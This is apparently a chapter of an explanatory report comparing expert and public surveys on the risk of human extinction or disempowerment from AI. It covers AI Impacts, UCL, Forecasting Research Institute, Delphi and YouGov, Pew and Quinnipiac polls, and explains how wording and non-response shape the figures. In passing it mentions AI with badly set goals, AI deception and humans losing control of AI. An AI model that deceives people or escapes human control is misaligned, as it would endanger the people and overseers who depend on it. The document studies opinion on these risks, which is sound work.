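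The real answers were close to this tipping point. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to the three wordings in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. SMARTmania reports a median of 10% for the pooled answers, but it would have been lower if two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The pooled share for 2024 is at the top of that range, which suggests a rise of several points at most.

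The mean, which is less sensitive to rounding, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Some of that rise could be chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, which is plausible for such a wide spread, random variation could move the 2023 mean by more than a point in either direction, and the 2024 mean could vary more because fewer people answered. A rise of two points is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and even a slight change in who replied could affect the mean as much as a change of opinion.

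Many respondents had probably not thought hard about their number. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, and their median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole group's. This is good evidence that the result did not come only from committed worriers. It also means that for many people 5% was a quick guess, and the step from 5 to 10% may reflect a vague change of mood more than a new calculation.

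Researchers also disagree deeply about the risk. In the December 2024 answers, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this that the field cannot agree on anything. That is too strong, since half of the answers lie between those two figures and even a 1% chance of losing human civilisation would be alarming. But with the top and bottom quarters differing by a factor of at least 25, the field has no consensus that the danger is large or that it is negligible.

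### What researchers want

Support for safety research has grown more clearly than estimates of the chance of catastrophe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47% of researchers in 2016 thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 68% in a separate survey in 2019. In AI Impacts' later rounds, the share was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT, when few famous researchers were warning the public about extinction.

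Researchers could support safety work without worrying about existential risk. The 2019 survey described AI safety as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher who worries only that a medical program will misread scans could want more of it. The growth in support does show that safety had become an ordinary research subject.

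Researchers are much more divided about speed. AI Impacts asks which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The split was almost the same in 2023, as the technology news site The Decoder reported in *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. About 35% were on each side, but 15.6% wanted progress to be "much faster" and only about 5% wanted it "much slower". The "much slower" group had grown to 9% by the end of 2024, though the answers don't show how many of its members would support a law to enforce a slowdown.

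The even split is easier to understand given researchers' hopes for AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median researcher gave a 20% chance to an "extremely good" long-run effect and 5% to an "extremely bad" one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Even researchers who agree on the size of the risk could disagree about pace, with some wanting faster progress for the cures it might bring and others wanting slower progress because the cures can wait and extinction is permanent.

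In AI Impacts' surveys, more respondents worry about false information than about misaligned AI. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came next, at 77%. Between 69% and 72% said the same about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The figure for a powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. False information was also the leading worry in 2023, as The Decoder reported.

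The ranking may partly reflect how likely researchers thought each scenario was. Deepfakes already exist, and worrying about them doesn't require accepting a theory about the goals of future machines. Some of the concern about dangerous groups may also be concern about extinction, since the example given was engineered viruses. And 46% is a large share for a scenario that the profession's panel had treated in 2009 as a matter for futurists and science-fiction authors.

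### Since December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of the latest round of its survey in September 2026, 21 months after researchers had answered. Their answers predate the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter, and the resignations and warnings of 2026, so they cannot show whether these events changed anyone's mind.

In a more recent and much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Asked whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% of the researchers found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. Yet nearly half expected AI to have a good effect on humanity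 in the long run, and about 10% expected an extremely negative one.

The answers about self-improvement suggest that the discussion has moved a long way, although the surveys asked different questions. In the 2016 round, half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. In October 2026, 26% told Cybernews that AI could already help to build better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. AI could speed up its own development in this way without setting off an intelligence explosion. A sample of 103 also has a margin of error of about ten points, even if it is random, so the gap between the 40% who wanted a slowdown and the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024 could easily be chance.

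## Why do surveys of researchers give such different answers?

In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. Depending on which figure a journalist reports, readers could conclude that AI researchers fear for humanity's survival or that hardly any of them do. Both surveys can be accurate, because the results depend on how pollsters ask the question, who replies, whom the pollsters count as an expert, and what the respondents already know.

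### An open question and a request for a number

Researchers in more than 90 countries answered UCL's question, "What worries you most about AI?", in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading 3,718 of the answers and sorting them by hand into about 50 topics. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

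The percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so most people mentioned only one or two worries. This limits the percentage any one worry can reach. Almost nine in ten researchers did not mention malicious use, the most common worry, but that doesn't mean they think it is harmless. The result also depends on how the topics are divided. Karanam counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three could make up as much as 8.4% of answers.

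An open question shows what respondents think of first, and most of these researchers clearly thought first of how people use the AI that exists today. That is not enough to support Karanam's conclusion that researchers are not concerned about extinction. Some did reject that concern outright. One respondent wrote about harmful uses of fairly "stupid" AI and expressly denied being worried about a superintelligent system gone rogue. But the rest were not asked about this danger and did not say what they thought of it.

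AI Impacts names the danger and asks how likely it is. Like Ruth, the bus driver in the earlier example, a person can sound calm when answering one kind of question and worried when answering the other. A researcher who builds language models for hospitals might see patients act on false medical advice every week and also think there is a 10% chance that people will eventually lose control of AI for good. She would answer "misinformation" to UCL and "10%" to AI Impacts without contradicting herself. If 48 in every 100 researchers were like her, and another three gave at least 10% but named existential risk first, both surveys would get the results they got.

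AI Impacts' own data suggest that such people are common. According to Portfolio, only 43% of respondents in the same round said that AI causing a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern, far fewer than said the same about false information.

### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and he wanted funders to pay for proper studies of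 each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in the same article and later in a list of answers to critics that AI Impacts published. She points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Governments also have to guess, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on expectations about its future. She accepts that the respondents' guesses are unreliable and that nobody should act on the exact figures.

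Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI is a fair criticism of the older question, which asks about its long-run effects. The 51% comes from the newer question about extinction or disempowerment, which doesn't assume HLMI. His complaint about careless guessing applies to both questions. Some critics go further and suspect that people who write 5% mean something like one in a million. Grace answers that such people would write 0 or 1%. Her reply is even stronger for the 51%, because people are unlikely to round one in a million up to 10%.

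Grace also concedes that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability people give. Headlines tend to omit this distinction, but a newspaper that reports a 10% chance of extinction is misreporting the survey.

### The people who did not reply

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the December 2024 round, and 1,489 people answered one of the three versions of the newer question. Of those, 51%, or about 759 people, gave at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the other 18,385 would have given at least 10%, to about 96%, if all of them would have.

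lowest possible share = 759 ÷ 19,874 ≈ 4%

highest possible share = (759 + 18,385) ÷ 19,874 ≈ 96%

AI Impacts invited some people by mistake, but excluding them barely narrows the limits. They made up 23% of those who replied. If they also made up 23% of those invited, about 15,300 people were eligible and the limits are 5% and 95%.

The replies alone therefore rule out very little. But the extremes are not believable, because they require everyone who didn't reply to be on the same side. It is more useful to ask how different the majority who didn't reply would have to be to change the conclusion. If 25% of everyone surveyed would answer 10% or more, the share among those who didn't reply would be about 23%, less than half the share among those who did.

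Most of the evidence on whether non-respondents differ that much comes from the 2023 round, in which 15% replied. The invitation was vague, so most people who declined could not have done so because of the questions about extinction. Of those who looked at the questions, about 15% left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also considered the worst case for people who gave up partway. Even if the least worried 5% had left before the end, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the newer question, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%.

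AI Impacts also looked up details about many of the people who did not reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. Those who replied gave higher estimates of the risk, so a fuller response from this group would probably have made researchers look more worried.

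AI safety researchers were probably over-represented. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If the proportion was the same in 2024 and all of these people gave at least 10%, excluding them would lower the share who gave at least 10% from 51% to about 45%.

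Others do not take part because they dislike such surveys, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Twelve used it, and two of them said their reasons included wanting to prevent what they expected the research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of thousands are weak evidence, but this kind of refusal would make the survey overstate worry. Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior researchers, who get fewer emails.

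Expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. It's not obvious how this would affect estimates of catastrophe, since a person who expects AI to become very powerful may expect both greater benefits and greater dangers.

All this makes it unlikely that the 51% is wildly wrong, but it could still be off by ten points. More than 92% of those invited did not answer the question, and if 40% of these people would have put the chance at 10% or more, the true share would be about 41%. The reassuring checks also come from an earlier round with a higher response rate. Grace suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether those who then agree to take part give different answers.

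UCL's 3% is, if anything, less secure. Grace compares her survey with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which appears from its size to be UCL's. She says it had a 4% response rate and that O'Donovan and colleagues reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. She is comparing a rival's work with her own, but a low response rate weakens a reassuring result as much as an alarming one.

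### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. They know how AI systems work, but that does not necessarily make them good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. It also surveys members of the public.

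The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI is, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, today over 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, but 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

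An expert who considered these two futures equally likely, and no others possible, would put the overall risk at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. An expert who gave rapid progress only a one-in-ten chance would put it at 2.8%. So two people can agree about how dangerous each kind of progress is and still give overall estimates that differ by a factor of two.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't always give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists do, nor do specialists always give lower estimates than the public.

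Experts on the same panel can still disagree widely. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of these puzzles, so if OpenAI's announced solution holds up, AI solved one 14 years before that date. One result cannot show who forecasts well, but it is a reason not to assume that the lower estimates were more sensible.

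Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if governments and companies carried on as usual. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design, they put it at 21.5%.

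These numbers are less alarming given the study's broad definition of a catastrophic outcome, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or some equally serious harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same $100 billion as its threshold for the smaller disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm and that the thresholds for different types may not be equally serious. An expert who expects a cyberattack to cause more than $100 billion in losses could therefore give a high answer in the Delphi study without expecting AI to kill anyone.

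The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on the subject asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. None of them gave less than 5%, whereas a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave 1% or less.

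| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers with recent publications | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years in one wording, none in the others | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
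| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Five years | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |

Two of the estimates are 10%, but they are for different outcomes. If machines permanently took power without killing anyone, AI Impacts' question would cover it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's would not. If people used AI to design a plague that killed a billion people, and humanity later recovered, only the institute's question would cover it. The summit's question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war could count towards its 25%.

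The safety leaders have probably thought about the arguments more than anyone else in the table. But people who find those arguments weak seldom become leaders in AI safety or attend a summit about existential risk. Their median therefore measures the level of concern among people who are worried about AI, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the judgment of the best-informed.

### Does knowledge make researchers worry?

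In a 2025 survey, Severin Field tested experts' knowledge to try to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also invited safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with. Of the 111 who replied, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

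Many were unfamiliar with the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check themselves) and 63% for instrumental convergence, but only 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to his table, 37% knew at least a little about it.

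Field found that the respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while the other saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own. The second group tended to know more about safety research. Field infers that this gap in knowledge influences how people judge the risk, and he recommends that safety researchers start by explaining their basic concepts.

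Some evidence supports the view that knowing more makes people worry more. In the 2022 interviews described earlier, many researchers who had never heard of AI alignment found the argument for the danger valid. But knowing an argument does not always make people worry. Yoshua Bengio had known Stuart Russell's argument for years before it alarmed him. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had thought about them little.

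The opposite explanation is that worry leads people to learn the concepts. Field took his safety terms from reviews of AI safety research, which researchers have little reason to read unless they already think the subject is important. The safety researchers in his sample are an obvious example. They know the terms from their work, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Ten or so people who score high on both knowledge and worry could create some of the overall pattern, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else.

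A sceptic could also reverse Field's argument and say that the most concerned respondents worry because they don't understand how AI works, since they were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Field's explanation is that they are concerned with future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of present ones. That is plausible, but no better tested than the sceptic's explanation.

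To separate cause from effect, a researcher would have to decide at random who learns the arguments. Field did this on a small scale in his survey. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell and a news article that avoided existential risk, and asked for their opinions before and after reading. With 111 people, each group had only about 28 members, and a short text is a poor substitute for months of study, so the exercise could not settle the question.

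Both explanations are probably partly true. Low estimates from people who have never heard the argument are weak evidence about whether it is sound, as are high estimates from people who went into AI safety because of it. The most informative survey would question researchers who had studied the argument thoroughly for some reason other than already believing it.

### A rule for comparing surveys

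Before comparing two surveys, a reader can write out each result as a full sentence that states who answered, what share of those invited they were, what they were judging, by what date, and on what assumptions. If the sentences differ in anything besides the final number, the people surveyed may not disagree.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In December 2024, only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred a slower pace. Many researchers may have changed their minds in the meantime, but the surveys also asked about different things. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while the new survey asked about frontier AI, which is only the most capable part of it. A researcher who wants companies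 to stop racing towards superintelligence but wants hospitals to adopt AI faster could favour slowing or stopping in the new survey and still have told AI Impacts that they preferred a faster pace.

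## How many people know of the risk, and how much do they worry?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. In an online survey that August, about a third of respondents named AI without being prompted when asked what might end humanity. Very few Americans treated AI as the main reason to vote one way or another.

### Naming AI without a prompt

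The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more people to know about the danger, has measured awareness since December 2022. It asks people to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they list only "technology". The participants are about 300 adults in the United States who speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

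The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. With so few participants, chance alone can move such a figure by several points. The usual margin of error, which is wide enough to cover the true value in 95 out of 100 random samples, is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 39%. The margin of error for the difference between the last two surveys is larger, about 7 points, because both surveys could be off. A rise of 10 points is still more than chance would normally produce, but chance could explain the three-point rise between 2023 and 2024.

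This calculation assumes a random sample, but people who sign up for paid online studies are not a random sample of the public. They probably spend more time online than most Americans and see more news about AI, which would make the public look better informed than it is. Some participants also answer carelessly or contradict themselves, so the Existential Risk Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, as long as the same kinds of people signed up each time.

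A person can also count as aware without believing in the danger. Respondents can give three answers, and someone could write "nuclear war, a pandemic, AI" while thinking the third extremely unlikely. Someone else might write "robots" after seeing a film, without ever having heard of misalignment. The question also mentions extinction and leaves people to think of AI, which is easier than thinking of extinction when asked about AI.

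### Concern since 2023

Few polls ask about AI and extinction in the same words year after year, and Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI of any kind is rare. The most useful series comes from the polling company YouGov. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

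Some people objected to the way YouGov had led up to that question. It had first asked respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had told them about technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later, with 1,000 adult citizens. It removed the question about intelligence, moved the one about the leaders' fears to the end, and added the option to say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which one in ten chose. Again, 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions had not created the worry.

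The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity could end. AI ranked fifth. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about a world war, followed by pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). Alien invasion ranked last, with 25% at least somewhat concerned that it would wipe out humanity, which suggests that people can call themselves "somewhat concerned" without worrying much.

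Before naming any causes, YouGov had asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and only 43% were. That is illogical, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. Naming a specific cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine, so more people say they are concerned. This must raise the figure for AI somewhat too, though at 46% it is still far above the figure for aliens.

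The figure then fell. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a late 2024 survey with the same wording. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a wide gap between liberals and conservatives by 2026.

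Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, has a longer series on a broader question, which is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. People can answer "more concerned" because they dislike customer service chatbots, without thinking about extinction. The annual results appear in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

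| Year | Named AI among three possible causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov's wording) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | 7% (December) | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 12% (April) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% |
| 2024 | 15% (April) | 36% (November–December) | 51% |
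| 2025 | 24% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% |
| 2026 | 34% (August) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | 52% (June) |

In April 2023, nearly four times as many people said they were concerned about extinction from AI as thought of the risk without being prompted. Over the next year and a half, awareness rose slightly while concern fell by ten points, probably because of changes in the news. In April 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and the pause letter had just appeared, so a poll question about AI and extinction reminded people of something they had recently heard. By late 2024, people asked the same question were less likely to have heard about the risk recently. Those who list AI without a reminder have presumably absorbed the idea more firmly, and their number kept growing after the headlines stopped.

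Pew's series looks different from both. Unease about AI in daily life rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous, and has hardly changed since. But many more people now connect AI with extinction than did three years ago.

### How wording moves the figure

Several pollsters asked Americans about extinction in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Politico and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

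In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, one-third of respondents saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Before the summer, the magazine *The Argument* had polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

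| Poll | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | The same | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
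| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |

Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. Somebody can be concerned that a future system "could potentially threaten" human survival while expecting people to deal with the threat. The 46% of people YouGov counted as concerned had to be worried about the end of humanity itself. When YouGov repeated its question in 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Both figures are well below Quinnipiac's 73%, so much of the gap between 46% and 73% probably comes from the wording rather than a rise in worry.

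Much of the remaining difference comes from which answers each headline counts as worry. If only the graver answers count, the three polls are within five points of each other, even though they used different scales. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and in ABC's 33% saw a high risk. Somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to have regarded extinction from AI as a grave danger that autumn, and roughly another third were more mildly uneasy about it.

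The word "likely" is harder to interpret. YouGov's 44% includes people who thought the outcome only "somewhat" likely, and its sample covered all adult citizens, not just registered voters, so the fall from 44% to 27% between 2023 and 2026 is not evidence that the public became less worried. An earlier Yahoo and YouGov poll led to the headline that most Americans think AI *will* destroy humanity one day, in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*.

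Journalists also reword poll results. Politico summarized its result as 63% who "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams quoted that summary but changed "say" to "fear" in its title, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The summary line of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", although only 26% chose that answer and most of the rest chose something worse.

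In December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity sound far more pessimistic. But the public's answers are hard to compare with the researchers' estimates, because words like "moderate" and "significant" have no agreed numbers attached. One respondent may call a 5% chance of extinction moderate because it is unlikely to happen, and another may call it very high because of what is at stake.

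### A new political gap

In 2023, YouGov found that American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Pew Research Center found a similar reversal on its broader question, though there the views of both parties changed. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republican concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and had fallen to 49% by June 2026, while Democratic concern had risen to 56%. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but has changed little among moderates in both parties. Conservatives seem to have become less concerned about AI in daily life but no less worried that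 it could end humanity.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies in other polls from 2026. When YouGov asked in March about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

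Politico's poll grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61% on the right, but 17% on each side thought it almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that views on AI do not closely follow partisanship. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and this expectation mattered more than their party.

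The party of the president could explain some of the gap. In Pew's figures, Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every year of Joe Biden's presidency. The parties were level in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, and Democrats were more worried in 2026. People may trust a new technology more when their own party oversees it. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", so agreeing with them now means disagreeing with him.

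Who gives the warnings may matter as well. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested arguments for worrying about catastrophic risks, one of which was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. That fits the timing, since company leaders gave some of the most prominent warnings of 2026. It also seems odd, because a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A liberal who distrusts Altman could still reason that a businessman who admits his own product is dangerous is probably telling the truth, though whether people find such warnings sincere is a separate question.

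This kind of gap usually makes legislation harder, but so far the two parties' voters differ only in degree. More than four in ten conservatives told YouGov they were concerned. In September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined a forum in Washington to demand a stronger response to AI.

Age divided people earlier and just as sharply. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were more worried about extinction in general, though not about war or nuclear weapons. In October 2026 they were still the most pessimistic about AI, and 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or more.

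### Worries that come first

When people can compare extinction with other dangers of AI, they generally worry more about the others. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of growing inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Of the 16 worries that Travis M. studied for the website Clearer Thinking, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

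Chapman University regularly surveys Americans nationwide about what they fear. In the latest survey, from spring 2026, two fears about AI were among the top ten for the first time, as Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year, and another world war ranked second. AI harming the political process was third, and AI hurting the economy was seventh. Both AI fears are about damage to institutions that people depend on now.

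People also worry more about human misuse of AI than about machines acting by themselves. When a Quinnipiac University poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. So many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a war fought with AI weapons. The 33% who chose autonomous agents is closer than the 73% to the share who worry about losing control of AI, the danger that Hinton, Bengio and Russell mostly talk about.

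This order of worries resembles the researchers' own. They too put false information and manipulation ahead of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

### What voters do with the worry

Jain's poll for *The Argument* is the best test of how far belief in the danger affects people's priorities, because the same voters answered questions about both. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not choose AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

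Only about 7% of voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top two issues (2% of all voters ÷ 27%), compared with between 5 and 6% of voters who do not think extinction likely (4% ÷ 73%). Rounding could shift such small numbers, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter barely more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

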